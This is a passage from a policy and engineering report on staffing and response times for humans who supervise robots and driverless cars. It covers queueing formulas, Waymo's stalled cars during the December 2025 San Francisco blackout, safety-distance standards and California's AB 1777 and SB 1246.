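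Fan-out is an upper limit, because it assumes that each robot needs help just as the steward finishes with the previous one. In practice, robots wait while the steward is busy, and the steward may be slow to notice that a robot needs help. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell added these waits to the formula in a 2008 study of people controlling several simulated drones. The predicted number of drones per person fell by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of what was happening. It fell by 36% even with a highly automated system that needed operators only for exceptions.

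Cruise's robotaxis offer a rough comparison from real operations. In November 2023 the company told CNBC that its cars received remote assistance for 2 to 4% of their time on the road, which implies a fan-out of 25 to 50 cars per assistant. But Cruise had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, and said that staff answered more than 98% of calls within 3 seconds. The company was evidently paying for a good deal of idle time to answer quickly.

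### When calls arrive at random

Suppose a company runs 60 robots, each of which calls about once an hour for 2 minutes on average. Two stewards would be too few, even though the fan-out estimate is about 30 robots per person. The robots create 120 minutes of work an hour, which is all the time two stewards have. Because calls arrive unevenly, three robots will sometimes call at once and one will have to wait, and the stewards have no spare time to catch up. The queue would keep growing until so many robots were waiting that few were left to call.

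Call centers have used a formula for this problem, Erlang C, for about a century. Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies it to remote operators of vehicles. It needs two quantities:

- A, the average number of calls in progress if nobody had to wait. Here it is 60 calls an hour × 2 minutes ÷ 60 minutes = 2.
- N, the number of stewards, which must be greater than A.

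The chance that a call has to wait is

P = X ÷ (Y + X)

where X = (Aᴺ ÷ N!) × N ÷ (N − A), and Y is the sum of Aⁱ ÷ i! for every i from 0 to N − 1.

With three stewards, X is (8 ÷ 6) × 3 = 4, and Y is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. The chance of waiting, P, is therefore 4 ÷ 9, or 44%. The chance of waiting longer than a time t is P multiplied by e^(−(N − A) × t ÷ s), where s is the average length of a call. For 30 seconds, the multiplier is 0.78, so about 35% of calls wait longer than 30 seconds.

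| Stewards | Share of time busy | Calls that wait at all | Calls that wait over 30 seconds | Wait of the last robot if all 60 call at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 44% | 35% | 38 minutes |
| 4 | 50% | 17% | 11% | 28 minutes |
| 5 | 40% | 6% | 3% | 22 minutes |
| 6 | 33% | 2% | 0.7% | 18 minutes |

Five stewards can answer nearly everyone promptly, but each is idle 60% of the time. A manager who looks only at how busy the staff are might cut the team to three, which would increase the share of slow answers more than tenfold.

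Waits also increase sharply when calls become longer or more frequent. If the average call takes 4 minutes instead of 2, the share of calls that wait over 30 seconds rises from 3% to 49% with the same five stewards. Calls might get longer because a software update has resolved the easier problems and left only the harder ones. A wet evening that doubles the number of calls has nearly the same effect.

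Larger teams are more efficient because a lull among some robots offsets a rush among others. With 600 robots, 26 stewards can achieve about the same 3%, or one steward for every 23 robots, compared with one for every 12 in the smaller fleet. But having fewer stewards per robot makes big companies more vulnerable if all the robots call at once. The last of the 600 would wait 46 minutes, about twice as long as in the smaller fleet.

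Some requests cannot wait. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) examines automated vehicles merging into traffic, where a supervisor has to take charge of a difficult merge immediately. The relevant figure is then the chance that every steward is busy when the call comes. For the 60 robots, the standard formula for a system without a queue gives about 3.7% with five stewards and just under 0.1% with eight. If each unanswered call could kill someone, one in a thousand would still be far too many, and the robot should not depend on the call.

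All these formulas assume that robots call for help independently of each other. Waits can be much longer when many call at once. Goodall calculates that 19,072 operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States if every vehicle drove itself, needed help once every 397 hours and occupied an operator for 5 minutes each time. But Boston's roads hold about 147,000 vehicles at any moment, and if something stopped them all, the last would wait 35 minutes for help even if all 19,072 operators were on duty and helped no one else.

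Goodall's rate of one call per 397 hours is also likely to be optimistic. It is based on how often Waymo's test cars handed control back to a human in California in 2018, but a car can request advice without handing over control. At that rate, a fleet of 3,000 vehicles driving constantly would keep less than one operator busy. Waymo has 70 operators on duty, which suggests that its cars call much more often, that the company keeps a large reserve, or both.

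### The San Francisco power cut

These formulas leave out events like the power cut of December 20, 2025, when hundreds of Waymo cars encountered dark traffic signals on the same evening and many sent remote operators the same request.

The first traffic signals failed at about noon, and the cars handled the outage for several hours. Waymo (2026) reported to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that at about 5 pm the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above the usual level. Each car was supposed to wait for an answer before crossing, and some waited at the intersection.

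The following times show how the delays affected emergency crews. They come mostly from SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which draws on fire and emergency department records.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking other crews |
| About 3 pm | Waymo begins to recall some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
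| About 5 pm | Requests from the cars far exceed the normal number |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a stalled Waymo car stops it on the way |
| 5:28 pm | City staff call Waymo's hotline about the ambulance |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers call about another car, which is blocking a fire crew on Grant Avenue |
| 5:53 pm | The dispatcher handling the Grant Avenue call is still on hold |
| 5:55 pm | City staff call again about the ambulance, and Waymo suspends its service at about the same time |
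| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives its largest number of reports about the cars |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late, and a stalled car delayed a city transit vehicle by 41 minutes. Between 2 pm and midnight the city recorded 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Problems continued after the service was suspended because the cars already on the streets still had to park or return to a depot.

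Senator Dave Cortese, the author of SB 1246, has described the scale of the failure with two figures. His office's *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles* cites about 1,500 stalled Waymo vehicles and delays of up to 53 minutes for responders who called for help. The first figure is wrong, and the second is easy to misread.

Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, an average of nearly two per car. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, also mistook stops for cars when it wrote of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its summary of a hearing on the event.

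Even the number of stops is an imperfect measure. Waymo points out that it includes cars waiting in ordinary traffic, and that more than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the remaining 4%, about 64 stops, someone had to collect the car. But the count leaves out every stop shorter than two minutes. It also doesn't distinguish three-minute stops from thirty-minute ones, and Waymo has kept their lengths confidential.

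The 53 minutes are in the city's records, but they come from a single call, which one member of staff spent mostly on hold. Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline that afternoon and evening, totalling 2 hours and 36 minutes. Without the longest call, the average was about three and a half minutes. That is still a long time when a car is blocking a fire engine, and some calls may have been short because the dispatcher gave up. These figures also measure the wait on a telephone line for emergency crews, not how long the cars themselves waited for an answer, which nobody outside the company appears to know.

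Waymo and the SFMTA also disagree about how often first responders moved the cars. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved by hand. The SFMTA counted at least four incidents and believed the true number was higher, because crews in an emergency have more urgent work than filing reports.

### Why the queue grew

Waymo may have had enough people overall. It wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and only occasionally asked for confirmation. If every crossing had required a 30-second answer, that would have been about 58 hours of work, which 70 agents could finish in 50 minutes. (Waymo has not published how many agents were on duty that evening, and they were also serving other cities.) More likely, the requests came close together, took longer than usual or could only go to some of the agents. According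 to Waymo's reply to Markey, a request goes only to an agent certified for that type of task, so not every agent on duty can answer every request.

Delays can also create more requests for help, because a car waiting in an intersection holds up the cars behind it, which may then need help too. Stanford CIS, a center for internet law and policy, noted in a commentary that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Staff may have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if each agent sees only one car at a time and takes the next request.

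There had been some warning of the event. On June 8, 2025, according to the SFMTA, dispatchers called the same hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text message from the mayor. In December the mayor had to contact the company again.

Waymo has mainly responded by reducing how often its cars request remote help. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more context, so they send fewer requests. At a hearing in March 2026, its director of product management, Chinmay Jain, said cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals (Wang 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). An internal alert also warns staff when these requests suddenly increase.

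This is a better solution than hiring enough people for the worst evening of the decade, and it should work well in the next power cut. It may not help in an earthquake, a flood or a mobile network failure, when the cars would request help with different problems. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that the supervisors at the hearing also asked about extra staff, but Waymo's representative could not give a number.

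### A staffing ratio or an answer time

A regulator can try to prevent long queues by fixing the number of robots per steward or limiting how long a call may wait. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*, though they have since relaxed the rule. Earlier versions of SB 1246 also proposed ratios, which a later section covers.

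A ratio of robots to stewards is easy to check, because an inspector can count the people in the room and the robots on the road before anything goes wrong. The ratio also limits how long robots wait when they all call at once. The longest wait is roughly the number of robots per steward, minus one, times the length of a call. With three robots per steward and 2 minutes per call, the last robot waits about 4 minutes.

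But a ratio doesn't account for how often the robots call. One steward can easily handle 12 robots that each call once a week, but not 12 that each call every ten minutes. Large teams are also more efficient, so a rule of one to 12 would force the company with 600 robots to employ 50 stewards when 26 would give the same everyday service. The rule also gives companies little reason to make their robots more independent, since robots that never call would still need just as many stewards.

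A limit on answer times deals with these problems, because the company has to meet it however many calls arrive. The regulator should measure the time from when the robot or the person at the scene calls for help to when someone with the power to act responds. A recorded greeting should not count as a response. The limit should not be an average, because a company could then meet it by answering most calls in two seconds and leaving the rest for an hour.

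Even a well-defined limit can miss the event that matters most. A fleet of 60 robots that each call once an hour makes about 43,000 calls a month. If a blackout causes all 60 to call at once and five stewards are on duty, 55 of those calls will wait longer than 30 seconds, but they make up only about 0.1% of the month's total. The company would still meet a target of answering 95% of calls in time. The regulator should examine the worst hour of each month separately and should not let companies exclude emergencies from the figures.

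A measured answer time seems the better rule for ordinary days, but no realistic staffing can guarantee quick answers when every robot calls at once. If calls last 2 minutes and must be answered within 30 seconds, the company would need one steward per robot. Zoox described a more practical approach in its reply to Markey. It monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, brings in more people, transfers calls to another center or reduces the number of robotaxis available. This works like a staffing ratio that tightens as calls increase, although it cannot remove cars already in an intersection.

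Regulators could also test the support center before a real disaster. The SFMTA wants companies to write emergency plans that scale with their fleets and to rehearse them with city agencies, in tabletop exercises and sometimes on the road. A useful exercise would send the center several hundred simulated requests within a minute, without warning the staff, while a firefighter calls the hotline about a blocked street. The results would show how long the last robot waited, whether the firefighter got through, and how many of the robots could have cleared the road without human help.

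## How a response window is calculated

An engineer who sets a response window has to work backwards from how quickly the hazard can cause an injury. A staffing ratio or a limit on answer times can make a company respond promptly, but neither shows whether the response will come soon enough to prevent the injury.

### The time budget

The calculation is a simple sum:

detection + alert + understanding + action + machine stopping time + margin ≤ time from first sign to harm

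If the left side is larger, the steward will be too late, however conscientious they are.

| Term | What it covers | Who mostly controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | From the first sign of trouble until a person or sensor notices it | The maker, for sensors; the employer, for people, through shifts, lighting and other duties |
| Alert | Getting a warning to the steward, including network delay and any queue | The company that runs the robots |
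| Understanding | Working out what is wrong and what to do | The steward, with help from training and good screens |
| Action | Reaching the control and using it | Whoever decides where the control is |
| Machine stopping time | From the command until the robot is no longer dangerous | The maker, and whoever loads the robot |
| Margin | Errors in the other figures | The safety engineer or regulator |
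| Time to harm | From the first sign until someone gets hurt | Whoever sets the robot's speed, its force and its distance from people |

A steward who watches the robot directly needs no alert, so the alert term is zero. The steward has very little control over the other terms, which is another reason not to blame them automatically for a late stop.

The response window is the time the person has to respond, which equals the time to harm minus the stopping time and the margin. If the window starts when the robot calls for help, the calculation must also subtract the time the robot takes to detect the problem.

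Engineers were doing this kind of calculation for robot arms in the 1980s. Etherton (1987), in *Systems Considerations on Robot End Effector Speed as a Risk Factor*, added up the time a person needs to perceive, decide and move, then the time the controller and brakes need. The aim was to keep an arm from overrunning far enough to crush a programmer against a fixed object. Helander and colleagues compared the human response time with the time the arm takes to reach the person (distance divided by speed). They also counted failures in which the person had time to react but decided that nothing was wrong. A response-time calculation covers only lateness, so a steward can have plenty of time and still fail to prevent the injury.

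### Distances for fixed machines

The best-established version of the budget converts time into distance. Suppose a worker walks towards a press and breaks a light beam, which triggers a protective stop. The beam has to be far enough away that the press stops before the worker reaches it. ISO 13855, the standard on where to put such safeguards, long used this formula:

S = K × T + C

The minimum distance between the beam and the danger is S = (K × T) + C, where K is the person's approach speed, T is the total stopping time, and C is an allowance for how far someone can reach past the beam before it reacts. If a press takes 0.5 seconds to stop, the person walks at 1.6 metres per second and the allowance is 0.13 metres, the beam has to be at least 0.93 metres away.

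The 2024 edition of EN ISO 13855 splits the allowance into one part for reach and another for effects such as measurement error and weakening brakes, according to *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from the safety equipment maker Pilz. The approach speed is 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2 metres per second for a moving arm. An engineer measuring a new machine's stopping time takes ten measurements and uses the highest.

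An automatic stop has the advantage that the worker does not have to notice anything, so the formula has no term for human reaction. An engineer could add a steward's intervention time to T, but the distance would grow quickly.

The assumptions suit a factory much better than a dining room. ISO limits the standard to the protection of people aged 14 and over and does not consider anyone who runs, jumps or falls towards the machine. A child running at 3 metres per second covers nearly twice the distance in the same time as someone moving at the standard's walking speed. The standard also excludes falls under gravity, so a restaurant cannot use it to work out how far diners should sit from a humanoid that might collapse.

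### When the robot moves as well

Mobile robots and collaborative arms can use speed and separation monitoring, in which sensors track people and the robot slows down or stops before anyone gets too close. The required distance changes from moment to moment. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots, calculates it with a formula that *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* reproduces:

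Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

- Sh is how far the person moves while the robot reacts and brakes.
- Sr is how far the robot moves before it begins to brake.
- Ss is how far it moves while braking.
- C is the allowance for reach.
- Zd and Zr cover uncertainty about where the person and the robot are.

For example, a robot moves at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It stops after 0.6 seconds, travelling 0.10 metres before braking and 0.25 metres while braking. Someone walking towards it covers 0.96 metres in the same time. With another 0.3 metres for reach and uncertainty, the robot has to begin its stop when the person is about 1.6 metres away.

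If a steward has to trigger the stop instead, the robot and the person both keep moving until the steward presses the button, so each second the steward takes adds 2.6 metres to the clear space needed between the robot and the person. A steward who takes 1 second needs about 4.2 metres, and one who takes 2.5 seconds needs about 8.1 metres. Few restaurants have that much room between the kitchen and the nearest table.

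Designers of collaborative workplaces often avoid these calculations by choosing one low speed for the robot. According to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, they typically base it on the worst collision that could happen there. This is simple, but the robot stays slow even when the room is empty. With reliable sensors, it can speed up when people are far away.

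### Where the 250 mm per second limit came from

When a technician has to stand within reach of a robot arm to program it, standards limit the arm's speed instead of relying on distance for protection. The usual limit is 250 mm per second, which seems to have been set before there was good evidence for it.

A 1986 American standard set the speed limit, and ISO proposed the same figure. *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations* (Helander and Karwan, 1987) reports that members of both the American committee and the US group advising ISO recognized that the figure was arbitrary. Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing organization, drafted a stricter limit of 6 inches (about 150 mm) per second, based on industry experience and foreign recommendations.

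Japan's recommended speed of 140 mm per second had the clearest derivation. It came from a small time budget based on the slow response time of 1.42 seconds in the 1984 experiment. But the experiment tested only 11 people, seven of them male students. According to Helander and Karwan, participants stopped the robot by releasing a button they were already holding, so the response time doesn't include reaching for one. The guidance let workers raise the speed to as much as 500 mm per second for a particular job.

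Slowing the arm does not help if people respond by standing closer. Helander and Karwan describe an experiment in which the Japanese researcher Nagamachi asked volunteers to stand at the closest distance they thought safe. When the arm moved at 46 cm per second, the median distance was 19.5 cm, which the arm would cover in 0.42 seconds. At 14 cm per second, the median was 1.3 cm, which it would cover in 0.09 seconds. Helander and Karwan warn that students in a laboratory may not behave like workers, but the result is a good reason to control distance as well as speed.

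Later documents explain the purpose of the speed limit more clearly. The Robotic Industries Association's *American National Standard for Industrial Robots and Robot Systems* (1999) says that the limit gives people enough time to withdraw or stop the robot. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual from the US workplace safety regulator, requires the robot to move slowly enough for a person to avoid it, and never faster than 250 mm per second. DGUV's *Industrial robots*, a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, advises even lower speeds where the robot could crush or shear a body part.

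The limit of 250 mm per second was meant for a trained worker who expects the robot to move and usually holds an enabling switch. It is not evidence that this speed is safe around a diner with their back to the robot.

### Ten seconds, then the car stops itself

UN Regulation 157 applies to cars that steer themselves within a motorway lane, at up to 130 km/h, while the driver does something else. When the driver must take over again, the car issues a "transition demand". The driver then has at least 10 seconds to respond before the car starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which usually means slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. The car may start this manoeuvre sooner after a severe failure.

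At 130 km/h a car travels about 360 metres in 10 seconds, and it has to keep driving safely all that way. The regulation, which comes from the UN's economic commission for Europe (UNECE), also requires the car to handle sudden dangers without the driver. If another vehicle cuts in at a lower speed, for example, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is longer than

closing speed ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

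The distance needed to lose the closing speed by braking at 6 metres per second squared is divided by that speed, and 0.35 seconds is added for delay. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, this gives a limit of about 1.2 seconds, which is barely enough time for a driver watching a film to look up.

The automatic stop at the end of the window matters more than the exact number of seconds. Because the car stops even if the driver does not respond, the window does not have to be long enough for the slowest driver or for one who has fainted. A robot that calls a reachable steward could likewise move to a safe state if nobody answers.

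A fully driverless car cannot hand over to a driver. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for such vehicles, including common safety requirements and a shared way to validate them, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

### How nuclear regulators count on people

Nuclear regulators have perhaps the most careful method for deciding when a safety case may rely on a person. If a plant needs an operator to open a valve by hand after a pump fails, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission compares the time available with the time required. The time available depends on physical processes, such as how long the water takes to fall to a dangerous level. The time required is how long the crew needs to diagnose the fault, walk to the valve and open it.

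The plant has to demonstrate the time required with real crews, and show a margin between that time and the time available. The margin covers whatever the demonstration left out, such as smoke, a jammed door or a slower crew. The commission's guidance on manual actions during fires defines an action as feasible if a crew can complete it in time, and reliable if different crews can do so repeatedly. One successful drill by the best crew shows only that the action is feasible.

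German practice goes further. Automatic systems are expected to control an accident for the first 30 minutes. Operators may act sooner, but the plant's safety must not depend on it.

A robot permit could require the same kind of demonstration as a nuclear plant, but with less paperwork. The company would calculate the time available to respond to each serious hazard, and unannounced tests with its own staff would measure the time required. Without a figure for the time available, the regulator has no basis for accepting a steward as protection against that hazard.

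### A worked example

In this illustrative example, a robot moves at 1 metre per second towards a person 3 metres away who is looking the other way and stands still. The robot will hit them in 3 seconds. It needs 0.6 seconds to stop, as in the earlier example, and the safety engineer wants a margin of 0.4 seconds. That leaves 2 seconds for everything else.

| Term | Attentive on-site steward | Distracted on-site steward | Remote steward | Automatic stop |
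|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.4 s | 2.0 s | 0.5 s | 0.1 s |
| Alert | 0 | 0 | 3.0 s | 0 |
| Understanding | 0.3 s | 1.0 s | 7.0 s | 0 |
| Action | 0.3 s | 1.0 s | 2.0 s | 0 |
| Machine stopping time | 0.6 s | 0.6 s | 0.6 s | 0.6 s |
| Margin | 0.4 s | 0.4 s | 0.4 s | 0.4 s |
| **Total** | **2.0 s** | **5.0 s** | **13.5 s** | **1.1 s** |
| Compared with 3 s | 1.0 s to spare | 2.0 s too long | 10.5 s too long | 1.9 s to spare |

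The attentive steward is watching the robot and has a wireless stop control on their belt. The distracted steward has to notice the robot, put down a phone and find the control, so they press it one second after the collision. The robot calls the remote steward when its software detects a problem. If the software can detect the problem in half a second, the robot should stop by itself instead of calling.

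Even the attentive steward's result depends on the generous assumption that the steward can see something is wrong when the robot is 3 metres away. A service robot approaches people all day and normally stops in time. If it usually begins to brake 1.25 metres from a person, the steward sees nothing unusual until it passes that point, 1.25 seconds before it reaches the person. The steward needs 1 second to press the control and the robot needs another 0.6 seconds to stop, so it still hits the person, though more slowly. The budget has to start from the first sign that a steward could recognize, which may come well after the fault.

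### Why the average is not enough

The example uses typical times, so a window based on them will often be too short. Intervention times cannot fall below zero, but some people take several times as long as usual. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, describes this pattern reasonably well.

Suppose the median is 2.5 seconds and sigma, which measures the spread of the logarithms, is 0.5. Any percentile is then

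median × e^(z × sigma)

where z is 1.645 for the 95th percentile and 2.326 for the 99th.

| Response window | Responses that come too late |
|---|---|
| 2.5 s (median) | 50% |
| 2.8 s (average) | 40% |
| 5.7 s (95th percentile) | 5% |
| 8.0 s (99th percentile) | 1% |
| 11.7 s (99.9th percentile) | 0.1% |

The average of 2.8 seconds is close to what drivers needed in the takeover studies, but a window of that length would be too short in two cases out of five. With the same spread (a sigma of 0.5) and a median of 1 second, about 8% of the attentive steward's responses also take longer than the 2 seconds available and use up some of the margin. In about 3% of cases, the robot hits the person.

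The spread of response times can matter as much as the median. Raising sigma from 0.5 to 0.8 leaves the median steward's response time the same but doubles the 99th percentile to 16 seconds. A company that wants a shorter window may therefore gain more by finding out why its slowest responses are slow than by training everyone to be slightly faster.

The percentile a regulator should choose depends on how often someone has to step in and how bad a late response would be. If a fleet needs 1,200 urgent interventions a year, a window at the 95th percentile means about 60 late responses, and one at the 99th means about 12. Twelve might be acceptable if the result is a bumped chair, but not if it is a crushed hand. Reducing the number to one a year would require a window of about 12 seconds.

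It takes many tests to find out how slow the slowest responses are. Taking the highest of ten measurements works for a brake, which behaves much the same each time. Ten tests of a steward have only a 40% chance of including a response slower than the 95th percentile. To show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of responses fall within the window, a company would need 59 tests in a row without a late one. To show the same for 99% of responses, it would need 299.

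The lognormal curve also assumes that everyone responds eventually. If a steward misses 2% of hazards altogether, no response window can cover 99% of them, however long it is. The machine can handle the missed hazards only if it acts when no answer comes.

### Which hazards leave time for a person

These figures suggest a practical division by how fast the harm develops.

| Time from first sign to harm | Main protection |
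|---|---|
| Up to about 2 seconds | Automatic; a steward can only limit the damage |
| 2 to 5 seconds | Automatic, with an attentive on-site steward as a backup |
| 5 seconds to about a minute | An attentive on-site steward can be the main protection |
| More than about a minute | A reachable steward, if the remedy works from a distance |

In the worked example, stopping and margin take 1 second. If a hazard develops in 2 seconds, the person has 1 second to respond, and half of the attentive steward's responses would take longer than that. That steward's 99th-percentile response time is 3.2 seconds, which brings the total budget to 4.2 seconds. A steward with a median response time of 2.5 seconds would need a budget of 9 seconds. Anyone who relies on a steward for a hazard that develops in 5 to 9 seconds therefore has to make sure that the steward is paying attention.

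The remote steward's part of the budget was 12.5 seconds. With the same spread, the 99th percentile is 40 seconds, not counting time in a queue. A reachable steward could therefore be the main protection only when the time to harm is at least about a minute, and at one minute the support center would have to be well staffed. If somebody has to go to the robot, the travel time must also fit within the time to harm.

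The boundaries are rough and would change if measured times were used. A better brake or a closer stop button might save half a second, which matters a lot at the top of the table and very little at the bottom.

### When nobody knows the time to harm

The response window is harder to calculate for robots with learned behaviour. An ordinary factory arm repeats a program, so an engineer can find its fastest movement and its shortest distance to a worker. Even then, OSHA notes, a complex program may contain rare movements that people do not expect, and artificial intelligence lets a robot change what it does as its sensor readings change. A humanoid that runs on a learned model could make a movement that its maker never saw in testing. Nobody can measure the time from first sign to harm for such a movement in advance, and there may be no first sign.

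An engineer does not have to predict what the robot will do if something else limits what it can do. If a separate safety controller keeps the robot below 0.25 metres per second and a barrier keeps people 1 metre away, the robot needs at least 4 seconds to reach them, whatever the model's output. The engineer can then reduce the speed, force and working area until the human has enough time to intervene before the robot causes harm.

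Speed is the easiest limit to calculate. With 3 metres of clear space, the distracted steward can stop the robot in time if it moves at no more than about 0.6 metres per second. The limit falls to a little over 0.2 metres per second for the remote steward and rises to nearly 2 with the automatic stop. A maker who finds 0.2 metres per second too slow to be commercially useful has a strong incentive to build the automatic stop.

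The learned model must not enforce its own speed limit, because the model might fail. OSHA advises that when safety depends on speed, a safety function should monitor it. DGUV explains that, for conventional arms under manual control, the European version of the industrial robot standard also allows the speed to go unmonitored if the worker holds a reliable enabling switch. That option would make little sense for a robot with learned behaviour and no one holding a switch.

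Limiting a robot's force helps when contact is likely. If the robot cannot push hard enough to injure someone, the response window no longer has to end at a collision. Whether the person can move away also matters. OSHA distinguishes a brief bump from contact that traps a body part against something, and says that contact with the face, temples and throat should be prevented or avoided. This is hard to guarantee around small children, whose faces may be level with a humanoid's hands.

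Limiting the **area** increases the distance to people and can keep the robot away from stairs, doorways and hot stoves. It is also the only one of these limits that does much to protect people from a falling humanoid, because a speed limit does not slow a fall. A robot standing still can hit the floor in little more than a second, so people have to stay out of the area where it could land.

Some hazards remain however slow, weak or confined the robot is. It might hand a child a cup of boiling tea or serve peanuts to someone with an allergy. OSHA similarly notes that companies can use harmless-looking arms that lift only 3 kg in very dangerous applications. For these hazards, the regulator has to limit the robot's tasks. A permit could begin with carrying towels and empty trays, and add hot drinks once the company has shown that the robot reliably recognizes who should not receive one.

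## Response times written into law

California has written several response times for driverless vehicles into law since 2024, and the legislature's published analyses show how some of the numbers changed. For SB 1246, committee staff weighed traffic, cost and fairness to companies. Their analyses do not calculate a time limit from how soon blocking an ambulance could lead to a death.

### Thirty seconds to answer

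The earliest limits come from AB 1777, a 2024 act by Assembly Member Phil Ting that took effect on July 1, 2026. A company must keep a free telephone line open for emergency officials whenever its driverless vehicles are on public roads, and a remote human operator must pick up within 30 seconds. Each vehicle also needs a voice device through which an official standing beside it can reach an operator within 30 seconds. The DMV's April 2026 rules implement these requirements.

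Both limits protect police officers, firefighters and dispatchers. Neither covers a car's requests for help from its own remote assistants. SB 1246's later duty to respond "immediately" to those requests does not specify a number of seconds.

The act's time limit covers only how long a human takes to answer the call. It sets no deadline for that person to immobilize or move the vehicle, so a company could answer every call in five seconds and still leave a car in front of a fire station for an hour.

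The operator must also have "situational awareness of all autonomous vehicles on public roads", according to the text on GovBuddy. A sensible reading is that the operator must be able to find any vehicle quickly and see what it is doing, since the literal requirement is impossible to meet for a fleet of 3,000.

California's thirty-second limit is generous compared with the standard for answering emergency calls. The National Emergency Number Association, a professional body for American 911 centers, asks them to answer 90% of calls within 15 seconds and 95% within 20. But that standard allows some calls to take longer, while California's limit applies to every call. A company's operators will occasionally all be busy at once, so even a well-run company will sometimes break the rule.

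It is not clear that anyone outside the company would notice if it answered calls late. The DMV may not renew, reinstate or expand a permit unless the company certifies that it complies fully. The SFMTA objected to relying on this self-certification and wanted monthly reports of how many calls connected within 30 seconds, within one minute, within two minutes or later. This would have been a clear improvement, because the DMV could have distinguished a company that often answers in 35 seconds from one that occasionally leaves a dispatcher waiting for half an hour. Cities can do some of this checking by comparing the company's claims with their dispatch centers' phone records.

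Most trucks above 10,001 pounds are exempt from the voice device and certification requirements but not from the telephone line requirement, so a firefighter beside a stalled truck needs the right phone number.

### Two minutes to redirect the fleet

When an emergency official sends a geofencing message under AB 1777, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

The company has two minutes to send the instruction. The California DMV says that vehicles already inside the zone must exit and that a company whose vehicles break the restriction may have its permit restricted or suspended, but it sets no deadline for the last car to leave. A car in the middle of a zone one mile across, averaging 15 miles per hour, would need another two minutes even on clear roads. News reports have made the rule sound stronger than it is. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting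 traffic tickets on California streets* describes officials clearing vehicles from emergency zones within two minutes.

The California DMV had little freedom to make the limit stricter. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains how the rules changed over three rounds of public comment between April 2025 and February 2026, the first draft's definition of the area went beyond the act. After objections, the department copied the legislature's wording. The company must now keep its vehicles away for as long as the official specifies, including any extension. San Francisco welcomed the closer match with the act.

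The order also does not help when a vehicle cannot move. In August 2025, a driverless vehicle became stranded near an active grass fire by Redwood City, south of San Francisco, and nobody could redirect it. A California Highway Patrol officer took about 30 minutes to get into the vehicle and move it, according to the Office of Senator Dave Cortese. A two-minute limit on sending instructions would not have helped, although a remote operator who answered quickly might have told the officer how to get in.

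Officials also have to arrange this in advance, and a company has up to 30 business days, about six weeks, to give them the information they need. A rural fire department that first asks during a wildfire may not get it in time.

### How SB 1246 lost its numbers

AB 1777 did not require companies to send anyone to a stalled vehicle. Senator Cortese's SB 1246 was meant to add that requirement. An early version, dated March 24, 2026, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) analyzes, would have required a local incident technician to reach the scene within 10 minutes of an accident or a first responder's request. It would also have required at least one remote worker for every three driverless passenger vehicles at all times.

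The same version limited how long a vehicle could block a traffic lane, crosswalk, bicycle lane or fire hydrant. The company had five minutes to move a vehicle that could still drive, and 30 minutes if the vehicle needed staff on site or a tow truck. Fines ranged from $1,000 for a drivable vehicle that stayed longer than five minutes to $10,000 for one that interfered with emergency work for any length of time. Three violations of the bill would have been grounds for suspending or revoking the company's permit.

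| Version in 2026 | Technician's arrival | Remote workers per vehicle | Clearing the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 24 | Within 10 minutes | 1 to 3 | Within 5 minutes if drivable, otherwise 30 |
| Amendments of May 14 | Within 20 minutes in 90% of cases | 1 to 5 | Unchanged |
| May 18 | DMV to set maximum times by regulation | 1 to 5 | Unchanged |
| Amendments proposed for June 22 | DMV to publish guidelines on reasonable times | No ratio | Fine if a vehicle blocks emergency work for over 30 minutes after a request |
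| Signed September 30 | Guidelines due by July 1, 2028 | No ratio | Same 30-minute fine |

The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) records the change from 10 to 20 minutes without giving a reason for either figure. Days later, the May 18 version of the bill replaced the 20-minute limit with a January 2028 deadline for the DMV to set maximum times.

The bill was weakened most in the Assembly. The Assembly Committee on Transportation argued in *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) that any maximum arrival time would set companies up for failure because traffic is unpredictable. It cited 194,547 police-reported crashes in California in 2023 and the average of 87 hours a year that Los Angeles drivers lost to congestion. The committee recommended removing the ratio and the five-minute limit, and replacing the maximum times with guidelines.

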